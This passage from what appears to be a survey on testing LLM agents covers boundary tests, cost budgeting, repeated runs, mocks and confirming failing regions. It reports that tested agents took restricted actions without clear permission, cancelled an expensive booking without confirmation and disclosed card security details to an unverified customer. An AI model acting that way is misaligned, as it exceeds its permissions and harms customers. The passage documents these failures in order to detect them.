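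*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 263 pairs of tasks in the same way. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, and the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half the tasks right but none of the pairs. An agent that ignores the task and decides at random gets at most 25% of pairs. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, though newer models have since replaced it. Some agents noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled before finding that no suitable seat existed.

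Sometimes an agent can't find out whether a rule permits an action. Zhao and Lin ran six models on 27 tasks after removing the records that would have shown whether the agent had permission. The agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly showed that they had no permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 runs in which agents took the restricted action with the records missing. Without those four tasks, the gap shrank to 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The four tasks required a complete running total or the consent of each person, so rules of that kind are worth testing a third way, with the deciding record missing.

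### Why closeness is a poor guide

So far the tester has known the rules. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposed ways to look for boundaries when the specification is incomplete or doesn't exist. AutoBVA, the tool that Dobslaw and colleagues built, automates this for ordinary programs. It looks for two inputs that are close together but have very different outputs, and ranks each pair a and b by the ratio

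distance between the outputs / distance between a and b.

One of the programs tested with AutoBVA turns a number of bytes into readable text. It converts 99,949 to "99.9 kB" and 99,950 to "100.0 kB". The outputs differ in length by one character and the inputs differ by one, so the ratio of output difference to input difference is 1. The ratio is 1/2 for 99,949 and 99,951, and zero for 99,951 and 99,952, which give the same text. AutoBVA picks a starting input at random, tries its neighbors and keeps the pairs with the highest ratios. For this program, it also found a very large number that gives "1000.0 EB" but causes an error when one byte is added.

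AutoBVA cannot determine whether a change in output is correct, so a person has to review the pairs. *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, a later version of the work, reports that AutoBVA found boundary candidates in more than 70% of 613 functions in the programming language Julia. AutoBVA's successor, SETBVE, looks for varied pairs as well as high ratios. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Gomes report in *SETBVE* that the new method finds candidates that AutoBVA misses. It was still improving after 600 seconds, while AutoBVA typically stopped improving after 30.

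The ratio doesn't work for the agents in this section. Lin and colleagues point out that two identical requests can lie on opposite sides of a rule, so the distance between them is zero. A tester could include the agent's state in the distance, but only with access to that state. The output distance is also unreliable, because a language model can word the same refusal in two very different ways, while "I have issued the refund" and "I have not issued the refund" differ by one word. These searches also try many inputs, which is practical for a function that runs in microseconds but not for an agent that needs minutes for each conversation.

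### AgentEval: exploring the agent by conversation

A tester who can't see the rules can still learn many of them by talking to the agent. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, present a tool called AgentEval that does this through the chat interface alone. It works as follows:

1. A language model plays the customer in 12 conversations of up to six exchanges each. One asks what the agent can do, two carry ordinary requests through to the end, and one repeats an earlier request to see whether the result is the same. In the other eight, the model explores behaviour it has seen little of.
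2. A language model gives each of the agent's replies a short label, such as "request confirmation". Replies that do the same thing in different words get the same label. A program then draws an arrow from one label to another whenever the second directly followed the first, and records what the customer did in between. The result is a workflow graph with the labels as its nodes.
3. For each node in turn, a language model writes tests that change one customer action there. If reaching the node takes several exchanges, the test first repeats the customer messages that led to it.
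4. A language model runs each test in a new conversation, and another one reads the conversation and decides whether the agent passed, failed or did neither clearly.

For an airline agent, the graph might show that the agent checks a booking, asks for confirmation and then cancels. One test has the customer say yes before the agent asks. Another has the customer insist on cancelling a booking after the agent explains that the rules don't allow it.

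Lin and colleagues tested AgentEval on the four τ³-bench agents, which ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The banking agent covers more services, so it got 16 longer conversations. AgentEval wrote up to 50 boundary tests per agent, and the researchers repeated the whole process five times. To see whether the graph helped, they also tried simpler ways of writing the tests. The table gives the average number of distinct boundaries each set of tests covered.

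| Agent | Conversations only | A random point in a conversation | Conversations and a summary of the graph | AgentEval, with a target at each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Retail | 36.2 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 42.6 |
| Telecom | 38.2 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Banking | 39.0 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 42.4 |

Showing the graph to the test writer helped only for the airline agent. Making the writer visit every node gave the highest average in all four cases, probably because it could no longer write several versions of the same obvious test. Duplicates made up 7% of the airline tests, down from 26% with conversations only. But for the telecom and banking agents, the gains over conversations only were no larger than the usual variation between repetitions.

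The tests found some serious failures. When a customer asked the airline agent to cancel an $8,872 booking, the agent did so without asking for confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next message, but the booking was already cancelled. The banking agent read out a debit card's security code, expiry date and last four digits to a customer who had got all three wrong. Such failures were rare, though. A language model with access to the agents' code attributed 81 failed boundary tests to real faults. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 43, or about two per set of up to 50 tests.

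Lin and colleagues also planted faults in the agents. AgentEval detected an average of 28 of 32 altered rules and 17 of 29 tools altered to return or store wrong data. The retail agent sometimes worked out the right value despite a faulty tool, so the fault did not appear in the conversation. Detection rates for faults in general are probably lower, because the researchers planted faults only in rules and tools that the existing tests involved.

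### AdaT²: one rule at a time

AdaT², by largely the same team, addresses a weakness in AgentEval's graph. A node such as "process an exchange" can involve several rules but doesn't specify what the agent should do in each case, so the language model that writes the test has to guess. AdaT² instead collects statements that each give one condition and the behaviour it requires. A language model extracts them from the agent's replies in 24 exploratory conversations. This works because agents often explain their rules, especially when refusing a request.

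For example, the airline agent explains that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. AdaT² can write a test directly from this statement, in which a customer with two business-class flights asks to move only the first to economy. It can also combine the statement with one of 91 general instructions for changing a test. If the instruction is to make two related inputs equal, the customer asks to move both flights, which the rule permits. The instruction to set a number to zero doesn't apply because the request contains no number.

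In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 possible pairs, but AdaT² could try at most 400. It therefore chooses them one at a time. It first takes the statement whose wording is least like those it has already used in a changed test, and then the instruction with the highest score:

score = a · b · 0.5^m.

Here a is an optimistic estimate of the chance that the instruction applies, b is an optimistic estimate of the reward if it does, and m is the number of times AdaT² has tried the instruction. Suppose one instruction has a = 0.95, b = 0.90 and m = 2, and another has a = 0.60, b = 0.90 and m = 1. Their scores are 0.21 and 0.27, so AdaT² chooses the second, although the first is more likely to apply.

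The reward is 1 if the agent passes the test, 0.5 if the result is unclear and 0 if the agent fails. Although the goal is to find failures, passed tests earn more because Lin and colleagues assume that the agent usually follows its rules, so a failed test is often a badly written one. The drawback is that an instruction that exposes real faults also gets a lower score.

Choosing pairs adaptively mostly reduced the number of attempts. To write 50 changed tests, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts for the airline agent and 53 for the retail agent, compared with about 75 and 71 when it chose pairs at random. This saving is modest because an attempt with an instruction that doesn't apply uses a call to the test writer but no conversation with the agent. Random choice covered only about three fewer additional boundaries. Several other adaptive rules did about as well as the one AdaT² uses.

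### How the two tools compare

Lin and colleagues gave their own reconstruction of AgentEval the same exploratory conversations and the same test-writing model, and removed its limit on the number of tests. Another language model, the auditor, had access to the agents' rules and code and was used to identify which tests were valid, which boundaries they covered and on which side. The third column gives the share of tests that covered a boundary correctly and checked only for behaviour that the agent's own rules, tools or documents define.

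| Agent and tool | Tests | Valid by the agent's own rules | Boundaries covered | Covered on both sides | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, AdaT² | 300 | 83.3% | 75 | 13 | 8 of 8 |
| Airline, AgentEval | 90 | 55.6% | 71 | 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Retail, AdaT² | 276 | 77.2% | 71 | 15 | 4 of 8 |
| Retail, AgentEval | 83 | 66.3% | 70 | 7 | 2 of 8 |
| Banking, AdaT² | 300 | 81.7% | 147 | 11 | not tested |
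| Banking, AgentEval | 91 | 68.1% | 82 | 19 | not tested |
| Telecom, AdaT² | 300 | 62.7% | 77 | 7 | not tested |
| Telecom, AgentEval | 86 | 47.7% | 64 | 1 | not tested |

A larger share of AdaT²'s tests than AgentEval's followed from the agent's own rules. Many of AgentEval's other tests were reasonable but checked for sensible behavior that no rule required, such as asking for a missing value. If tests justified by common sense also count as valid, AgentEval did better for three of the four agents.

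AdaT² found more planted faults than AgentEval, but it also had more than three times as many tests, so the comparison doesn't show that its tests were individually better. For the airline agent, its 210 additional tests covered only about four more boundaries and mostly added more tests of the same rules. AgentEval missed three faults in that agent. It had only 0, 3 and 1 tests of the boundaries those faults affected, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. When an agent sometimes behaves correctly despite an altered rule, several tests of that rule are more likely than one to catch the change.

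A simple baseline also did well. The researchers gave a language model all the conversations and asked it to write boundary tests, with no statements, instructions or graph. Its 126 airline tests found six of the eight planted faults, one more than AgentEval, but its 83 retail tests found only one. With the same number of tests, the baseline covered at least as many boundaries as AdaT²'s plain tests. However, the model stopped after 83 to 126 tests because it found nothing more to test, whereas AdaT²'s instructions kept producing new tests.

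The main purpose of boundary testing is to check that the agent tells the two sides apart, and neither tool did this well. For every agent, each tool covered both sides of less than a quarter of its boundaries. An agent that refuses every cabin change passes the test in which it should refuse, and only the matching test on the permitted side would reveal the problem. An easy improvement would be to require a matching test on the other side of the boundary for every test before moving on to a new rule.

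Real faults were again few. A human expert confirmed 12 in AdaT²'s 1,176 tests and six in AgentEval's 350, and nine of AdaT²'s 12 came from the retail agent. The quality measures also depend mainly on the auditor, whose validity judgments matched the human expert's on 85% of a sample of 60 airline tests. Two other models matched the expert on only 65% and 67%, so the validity percentages would probably be quite different with another auditor.

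A more basic limit is that AdaT² learns the rules from the agent it tests. If a rule never comes up in the exploratory conversations, AdaT² has no statement about it and can test it only by chance. If the agent consistently gets a rule wrong, AdaT² may record that behaviour as correct. For example, if the refund agent tells every customer that gift-card orders can't be refunded, although the company allows it, the resulting test would count a refusal as correct and the agent would pass. The method is therefore best at finding occasional lapses and changes between versions, and worst at finding a region where the agent nearly always fails in the same way.

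### Starting from the written rules

A developer usually has the rules and can write tests directly from them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *AgentOrca* for 78 actions in banking, healthcare and three other fields. They wrote every rule twice, in plain language for the agent and as program code. To book a driving test, for example, a customer must be old enough, be eligible for the test and choose a valid time. A language model writes test cases in which each condition is either met or broken, and the code works out whether the agent should go ahead.

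The expected result therefore doesn't depend on the agent's replies or a language model's judgment. The program also compares the final database with the correct one and confirms that the agent made the required checks before acting. An agent that books the test without looking up the customer's age fails even if the customer is old enough. The agents in the study ran on models that are now long out of date, but the design still works with new ones.

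Writing rules as code takes effort, and language models can do part of the work. EDGEGEN (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026), developed at the software company SAP, reads an agent's policy document and extracts its five most important rules. Five rules have 32 subsets, and each subset is a set of rules a customer might challenge at once. The program drops subsets that contradict themselves and searches the database for records that fit each remaining one. It then writes the customer's request and the expected response, and checks that the records exist and that the agent's tools allow the correct response. In one of its tests, a customer asks to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie, which the agent must refuse because the products are of different types.

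Of the 32 subsets, the empty one and the five with a single rule lie closest to the boundaries, so a tester who can run only a few tests should start with those six. Abichandani and colleagues used the tests mainly to improve agents, so their results don't show how many failures the tests would find. They also warn that their checks don't guarantee that the program has interpreted every rule correctly, so someone who knows the rules should read the extracted list, which takes far less time than checking every test.

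Tests based on written rules can cover both sides of every listed condition, including conditions the agent never mentions, so they are the better choice whenever the rules are available. Exploring by conversation is useful for someone who buys an agent from another company, and it can also reveal unwritten rules. In the AdaT² experiments, for example, an agent might refuse to book a flight for a past date although no rule forbade it.

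Rules show where an agent's behaviour should change, but its failures can also depend on differences that aren't in the rules. The refund agent's rules are the same for gift cards and ordinary cards, so a tester could cover both sides of every rule using only ordinary-card orders and miss the agent's weakest region. Running each pair of tests with both kinds of order would double the number of runs and cover that region on both sides of every rule.

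## Fitting the designs to the cost and randomness of language-model agents

A tester can run an image classifier thousands of times in an hour. A language-model agent may need minutes or hours for one run, and the tester pays for all the text it reads and writes. The same test can also end differently the next time, so the budget has to cover repeats as well as new combinations.

### What a test costs

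Suppose the tester writes m test scripts and runs each one r times. The total cost is

m · w + m · r · (a + u + j),

where w is the cost of writing and checking a script, and a, u and j are the costs per run of the agent, the simulated user and the judge.

The agent's cost depends mainly on the length of the task and the choice of model. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of $0.05 to $0.63 per run for seven models on office tasks such as scheduling, with running times of 53 to 204 seconds. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business websites, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $166 for 300 tasks, or $0.55 each. Long tasks cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports an average of $48.40 and 94 minutes per task, and GPT-6 Astra cost about $397 per task.

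Judging results and simulating users usually add little to the cost of testing. A small language model judged all 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro* for less than $4, and simulated customers in *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) cost $0.006 to $0.18 per conversation. Writing tasks can cost more than running them. *EnactToM* (2026) uses a program to write its benchmark tasks. Each draft cost $0.74, but the checks rejected so many that each accepted task cost $9.70.

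We can apply these prices to the refund agent with 648 combinations. Covering every pair of levels takes at least 12 rows. If the tester's software produces an array of 16 rows and each row gets five runs, the test takes 80 runs. The right-hand column shows the price of a test of the same size for an agent with long technical tasks.

| Item | Support conversations | Long technical tasks |
|---|---|---|
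| 16 scripts at $9.70 | $155 | $155 |
| 80 agent runs at $0.55 or $48.40 | $44 | $3,872 |
| 80 simulated customers at about $0.02 | $1 | none |
| 80 judgments at about $0.01 | $1 | $1 |
| Total | about $200 | about $4,000 |
| All 648 combinations, five runs each | about $8,200 | about $163,000 |

Writing takes three quarters of the budget for support conversations but only 4% for long tasks. These totals exclude staff time, which could easily cost more than $200. The 80 conversations would take one to five hours if run one after another, and the long tasks more than five days, but a tester can run many at once.

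Failures can also cost more than successes. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on each long task it failed and $101 on each one it solved. Harder tasks probably take longer even when the agent succeeds, so failure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who searches for failures can expect to pay more than the average cost per run.

Checking an agent after every update quickly becomes expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in success takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost only $227, or about three cents each, so the $5 to $15 range applies to tasks that are much more expensive to run than those in the study.

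### Repeats or new combinations

If the refund agent fails on a combination 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, five runs have a 17% chance, and ten runs have a 3% chance. Running the array once therefore gives little information about moderate weaknesses.

The tester can use the 80 runs to repeat one array five times or to run five different arrays once each. The tester can easily make a different array by shuffling the level names within each factor, for example by swapping "calm" and "skeptical" in every row. Each shuffled array still covers every pair, so either plan gives each pair at least five runs.

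The plans differ in how many larger combinations they cover. Request type, identity evidence and amount have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, and a 16-row array can cover at most 16 of them, however often the tester repeats it. Five shuffled arrays cover about 34 on average, and 80 random test cases cover about 32.

The next table gives the chance that 80 runs show no failure from a failing region. The pair is one request type with one kind of identity evidence, and it makes up 1/12 of all combinations. The triple adds a particular amount and makes up 1/36. We assume that the array contains 16 different triples and that its four extra rows repeat four different pairs.

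| Failing region | Failure rate there | One array five times | Five shuffled arrays | 80 random combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 30% | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| One pair | 100% | never | never | 0.1% |
| One triple | 30% | 63% | 49% | 51% |
| One triple | 100% | 56% | 5% | 11% |

The shuffled arrays do best in every row, but they do only slightly better than random combinations unless the agent always fails on one triple. On triples, repeating one array five times does much worse than using random combinations.

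With 80 runs, the covering array has lost most of its advantage, because random combinations miss a given pair of this size only 0.1% of the time and have about a 5% chance of missing at least one of the refund model's 134 pairs. With only 16 runs, random combinations miss the given pair 25% of the time, while an array never does. The array helps much less if the agent fails on the pair only 30% of the time. In that case, the array shows no failure 63% of the time, compared with 67% for random combinations. Covering arrays are therefore most useful when the budget is close to the size of the array and the agent behaves consistently.

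But new combinations need new scripts. At $9.70 per script, five shuffled arrays cost about $820 instead of $200. For the same money, the tester could run the original 16 rows about 70 times each, but those runs would still cover only 16 of the 36 triples.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a formula for this choice when the goal is to estimate the average. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance is (τ² + q/N)/M, as in the first section, where τ² measures how much p(x) differs between tasks and q is the average randomness of one run. If a script costs w and a run costs c, a budget B pays for M = B/(w + N · c) tasks. The variance is then proportional to

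(τ² + q/N) · (w + N · c),

which is smallest when

N = √(q · w / (τ² · c)).

The ratio q/τ² has to be estimated from data. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for about 34% of the variance of a single result, so q/τ² is about 0.34/0.66, or 0.52. If a script costs $9.70 and a run costs $0.58, the best number of runs per task is about three. The best number drops to one if a program can fill in a script for $0.74, or if each run costs $48.40.

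Other agents may be less consistent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores came from noise between runs rather than from the agent's configuration. The formula also assumes that the tester wants to know about tasks beyond those in the test. If only those tasks matter, τ² no longer adds uncertainty, and only repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty that remains. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers an intermediate plan that skips some tasks at random and uses the saved runs to repeat the others. This can reduce uncertainty about the average, but the skipped tasks may include a failing region.

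The tester could also use a pilot to decide which combinations to repeat, as Shen and colleagues do, but their smallest budget was eight runs per task. With five runs per row, it is simpler to try new combinations first and repeat the ones that fail.

### What else changes between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. The runs covered three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that passes tool results to the model) and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. Each of the twelve combinations went through all 500 tasks ten times, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

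Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents deterministic, because the computers that run the models introduce small differences. It also changed how well some agents worked. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tester should therefore run the agent at the temperature it will have in real use. All three models tested are now old, but this advice doesn't depend on their exact scores.

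Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agents then followed different strategies. For example, before deciding whether to pay, a refund agent may ask for the email address first in one run and look up the order first in another. Repeating a combination therefore also tests different histories, which partly makes up for the lack of new combinations. Logs should include the order of the tool calls and the length of the conversation, since the agent may fail only after certain histories.

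The choice of simulated user can affect results more than the agent's own randomness. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven customer models. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. Such conversations can pass while leaving part of the agent untested. For example, if a customer gives a matching email address in the first message, the test can't show whether a refund agent would have asked for one.

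A more expensive customer model does not always follow its instructions more faithfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.184 per conversation and followed all its instructions in 77.8% of conversations, while Gemma 31B cost $0.0175 and did so in 84.5%. Jain and Sandhu used a language model to judge this and ran each task once per customer model, so small differences between models are uncertain.

Real customers differ from all of these simulations. *Lost in Simulation* compares real and simulated customers on 18 retail tasks, with the old model GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks were chosen so that the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%, and the agent succeeded with 45.2% of participants in the United States. Success differed more between dialects, at 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single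 simulated customer with standard wording would not reveal this weakness, so dialect is worth adding as a factor, preferably with real people in some of the tests.

Results also vary with the judge. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge the same support conversations. GPT-5.4's success rate was 33.8% according to one judge and 58.6% according to another, although all five ranked it first among 17 agents. Comparisons between agents may therefore depend less on the choice of judge than success rates do. Asking judges more specific questions seems to help. Ye and colleagues had their judges score single requirements against logs and other evidence, and the scores matched human reviewers' scores on 95% of a sample.

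Tools can also fail or return different data. Ye and colleagues added random server errors and delays to some of their tests. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three runs stayed fairly stable, but the share they solved all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Random errors work for measuring this kind of reliability. In a covering array, the test software should instead produce each error at a fixed point, because every run of a row labeled "first reply lost" has to include that error.

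For the refund agent, these choices could look like this:

| What can change | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| Agent's model, temperature, instructions and tools | Keep them as in real use |
| Customer records and today's date | Reset them before every run |
| Tool errors | Set them according to the test combination |
| Model that plays the customer | Keep it fixed for comparisons, then repeat some tests with another model |
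| Wording, names and products | Vary them between runs and save the choices |
| Order of steps and length of the conversation | Let the agent determine them and save the full log |
| Judge | Keep it fixed and save the conversations for a second judge |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds time limits and rules for retrying failed requests to the list of causes. Both can determine whether a slow run counts as a failure, so testers should set them in advance and report them.

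### Testing parts of an agent with prepared replies

Testers can check for many possible faults without running a full conversation. They can replace the language model or a tool with a mock, a simple program that returns prepared replies, and test the remaining parts. For example, a mock model can request a refund of $100.01 to check whether the payment software blocks it. This test costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time.

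*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests from BMW and Amazon Web Services. In one test of a driver-assistance agent, prepared replies replace the model's during the greeting and a check of the car. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tires, and the test passes if the agent books an appointment with the right details. Kohl and colleagues test single components first, then how they work together, and run full conversations only if everything else has passed. They found this faster and easier to debug, but did not measure the improvement.

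By a rough calculation, starting tests late in a conversation can save a lot of money. In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 14 tool calls per run. If a test of the refund decision needs only two or three, it might cost $0.10 instead of $0.55. The money for 80 full runs would then pay for more than 400 of these tests. The real saving is smaller because the model still has to read the earlier conversation.

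Recordings of real failures can supply the prepared replies. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every input and output of the model and the tools during a run. A developer can later replay most of the run from the recording and execute only the part that changed. In one of the paper's six examples, an agent used an order number as the refund amount. The test replays the agent's faulty request and checks whether the new payment software blocks it.

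All six tests failed with the original software and passed with the repaired version. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51. Another 110 changes made no difference for the recorded input. For example, a recorded refund far above the limit can't show whether the software also blocks refunds exactly at the limit. The remaining 31 affected only details that the tests ignored. Each recording tests only one input, so the tester still needs other cases, including some on both sides of each limit. The study also used mocks in place of language models, so it doesn't show how reliable such tests are with a real model.

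The reverse arrangement gives a new model the old tool replies, and the tester compares its conclusions with the earlier ones. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes this for agents that investigate computer faults. This method avoids any risk to live systems, but the tester still pays to run the model.

A new model may also make a call that nobody recorded. *Firefly* (2026), a system that generates training data from real tool calls, returns the saved reply if the call is identical to a recorded one. For a slightly different call, a language model writes a reply based on similar recordings, and any other call gets an error. In *Firefly*, 78.9% of replies were exact copies of real ones. An error for an unrecorded call could make a good agent fail, so a tester should check such failures with the real tool.

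Fixed replies are especially misleading when the agent changes the records. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer but doesn't receive the confirmation. A careful agent looks up the order before trying again. If the mock returns the old record, the refund still appears unpaid and the agent pays twice, even though it was right to check. For this reason, Laskar and colleagues' mock tools use a language model that takes the customer's situation and the earlier calls into account. For refunds, a small test database would be simpler and more reliable.

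Tests of single steps also can't measure how often the agent reaches those steps correctly. Suppose the agent reaches the payment step correctly in 90% of conversations and handles a lost confirmation correctly in 95% of the tests that start there. Its success rate for the whole task would be 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, but only if the prepared conversations resemble the ones it produces itself. If its own conversations are longer or contain small mistakes, it may do worse. Some full runs are therefore still needed.

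Checking existing logs is cheaper still. For example, a program can search last month's conversations for refunds that the agent issued before checking the customer's identity. These checks need no new runs, so Bhardwaj reports savings of 100% for them. They can find past failures but can't show how a new version will behave.

Restarting from a saved point keeps more of the real system. The method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* saves the state of the conversation, agent and database before every customer message. A language model then picks a message that seems likely to affect the outcome and writes three alternatives. The conversation continues from the alternative least like the original, with the agent and tools running normally, so the records stay consistent.

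This method ran 12 conversations per task, eight complete and four restarted, and found 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process. Running 12 complete conversations per task found 13.6. The average number of tasks with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81, so most of the gain came from using fewer tokens to find failures. As in other adaptive searches, the failure rate of the restarted conversations doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use.

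### How the methods scale

Researchers have tried some of the methods from the earlier sections on complete agent runs and others only on robots or single answers. Boundary tests have the most direct evidence, because AdaT² and similar tools found real faults in customer-service agents. Reporting results by group is also common. In *WebArena-Pro*, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 67.2% of single-website tasks and 52.1% of tasks that spanned several websites. The evidence for the rules for dividing runs between groups comes mainly from experiments on single answers, but their mathematics does not rule out longer runs.

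Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, spread agent tests over possible sequences of tool calls. They generated 2,000 plausible sequences for each of three kinds of customer service, sorted them into 50 or 114 clusters and built a task from the most central sequence in each cluster. They measured the distance between two sequences by the changes needed to turn one into the other. Counting every change equally grouped sequences that differed in important ways, so they weighted the changes by hand. For example, replacing one flight search with another adds 0.33 to the distance, while replacing a search with a booking adds 1.

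The new tasks required more than twice as many combinations of tools as the original benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82–94% to 28–61%. But Keren and colleagues also made the customers less cooperative and added misleading records, so the drop doesn't show that spreading out the tests finds more failures. Space-filling designs may still be useful for numerical factors, such as tool delays.

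Covering arrays have worked on models that give single answers, as in M3-Test, and should also suit short agent runs. The restarted conversations support adaptive search, while the evidence for surrogate models comes mostly from robots and simulators. A surrogate for an agent would need a useful measure of similarity between tasks and enough runs to learn from. Liao and colleagues began with 30 random trials for a robot with only three factors. Thirty long agent tasks would cost about $1,450 before the search started choosing which tasks to run.

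| Method | Runs needed | Growth with more factors | Tolerance of random results | Distance measure | Use on language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | Ten per group for severe weaknesses, about 100 to show a failure rate below 3% | None if the groups stay the same; multiplies if each factor splits them | High | Not needed | Shown for results by group; plausible for optimized splits |
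| Space-filling designs | About 20 to test every 5% of each factor's range | None for single factors; exponential for all factors together | Medium | Needed, at least a scale for each factor | Shown for choosing varied tool sequences; plausible for delays and document lengths |
| Covering arrays | At least 12 for the refund agent's pairs, times the number of repeats | Slow for pairs; steep for larger combinations | Low with one run per row; medium with several shuffled arrays | Not needed | Plausible; shown only for single answers |
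| Boundary tests | n + 1 for a rule with n conditions, times the number of repeats | Proportional to the number of conditions | Medium, if both sides get repeats | Not needed for written rules | Shown |
| Adaptive search | A few restarts per task, or dozens of runs to train a surrogate | Small for restarts; steep for surrogates | Low for simple bisection; medium for methods that model the randomness | Usually needed | Shown for restarted conversations; plausible for surrogates |

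## Confirming that a failing region is real

Any of these methods can produce a list of failed runs. The failures may come from a failing region, but an agent that succeeds on 95% of all requests also fails occasionally for no particular reason, and some groups of tests will look weak by chance. The judge may also have marked successes as failures. A company should rule out chance and judging errors before it restricts or retrains the agent.

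### From one failed run to a claim

Suppose the refund agent fails a test in which an impatient customer asks in English for $60 back on an order paid partly with a gift card. The tester first reads the log to check that success was possible and the verdict was right, then reruns the test ten times. The original failure doesn't count, because it is the reason the tester picked this test. If the agent failed on only 2% of runs, two or more failures in ten reruns would occur less than 2% of the time. Models that always choose the most likely word mostly repeat their failures, as M3-Test's reruns showed, but an agent may succeed in some of the ten reruns.

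Next, the tester changes one factor at a time and runs each new version ten times. The results might look like this:

| Change to the test | Successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Calm customer | 5 |
| Refund of $20 | 3 |
| Conversation in Japanese | 4 |
| Order paid entirely by card | 10 |

Only the payment method clearly matters. If it made no difference, all six failures would fall among the gift-card runs just 0.5% of the time. A rise from four successes to seven would have been weak evidence, since chance alone produces a rise at least that large about 18% of the time.

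Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that substitute for each other. If a test contains both a gift card and a lost reply, and either is enough to make the agent fail, removing one leaves the failure in place and neither seems to matter. Delta debugging, described in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), is a more systematic search. The program splits a failing input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input with that part removed. It keeps any smaller version that still fails, and splits more finely if none does. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear. *DDOR* (2026) uses this method on prompts that a language model needlessly refuses, to isolate the smallest phrase that triggers the refusal.

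Ordinary delta debugging assumes that one run shows whether a shortened test fails. For systems with random results, Valle and colleagues run each shortened test 30 times, compare its failure rate with the original's, and check that it fails in the same way. They evaluated this method on an industrial elevator controller, whose tests contained thousands of passengers, and on a simulated wheeled robot. A faster variant provisionally accepts a shortened test after one similar failure and postpones most of the 30-run checks. Its median time was lower in every scenario, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six elevator scenarios.

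The shortened elevator tests reproduced the original failure more reliably than the full tests did, probably because fewer random events came before it. That helps a developer look for the cause, but the failure rate of a shortened test doesn't measure how often the policy fails on realistic inputs. The method is also expensive for long agent tasks, at about $1,450 for 30 runs of one version.

Before running more tests, the tester should describe the suspected region in words, clearly enough that someone who hasn't seen the results can decide whether a new request belongs to it. One such description is "returns of $100 or less on orders paid partly with a gift card, from customers who have proved their identity". The tester then writes new requests that fit the description, with different products, amounts and tones, and makes a copy of each, changing only the payment method so that the customer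 paid entirely by credit or debit card.

Suppose we test 20 such pairs. The gift-card request alone fails in 12, the card request alone fails in one, and both succeed in seven. If the payment method made no difference, each of the 13 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven against gift cards would occur about 0.2% of the time. The new tests also give a fair estimate of the success rate in the region. Gift-card requests succeed in 8 of the 20 pairs, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 61%.

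The twins show whether the region is weaker than its surroundings. The comparison matters because an agent that fails 30% of tests everywhere would still fail at least two of three new tests 22% of the time in any region. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates another part of the procedure by turning an explanation of a failure into new tasks that keep the suspected condition but change the context, then checking whether the same agent makes the same mistake. Across 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks, it collected 1,244 explained failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes.

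### Weak groups that appear by chance

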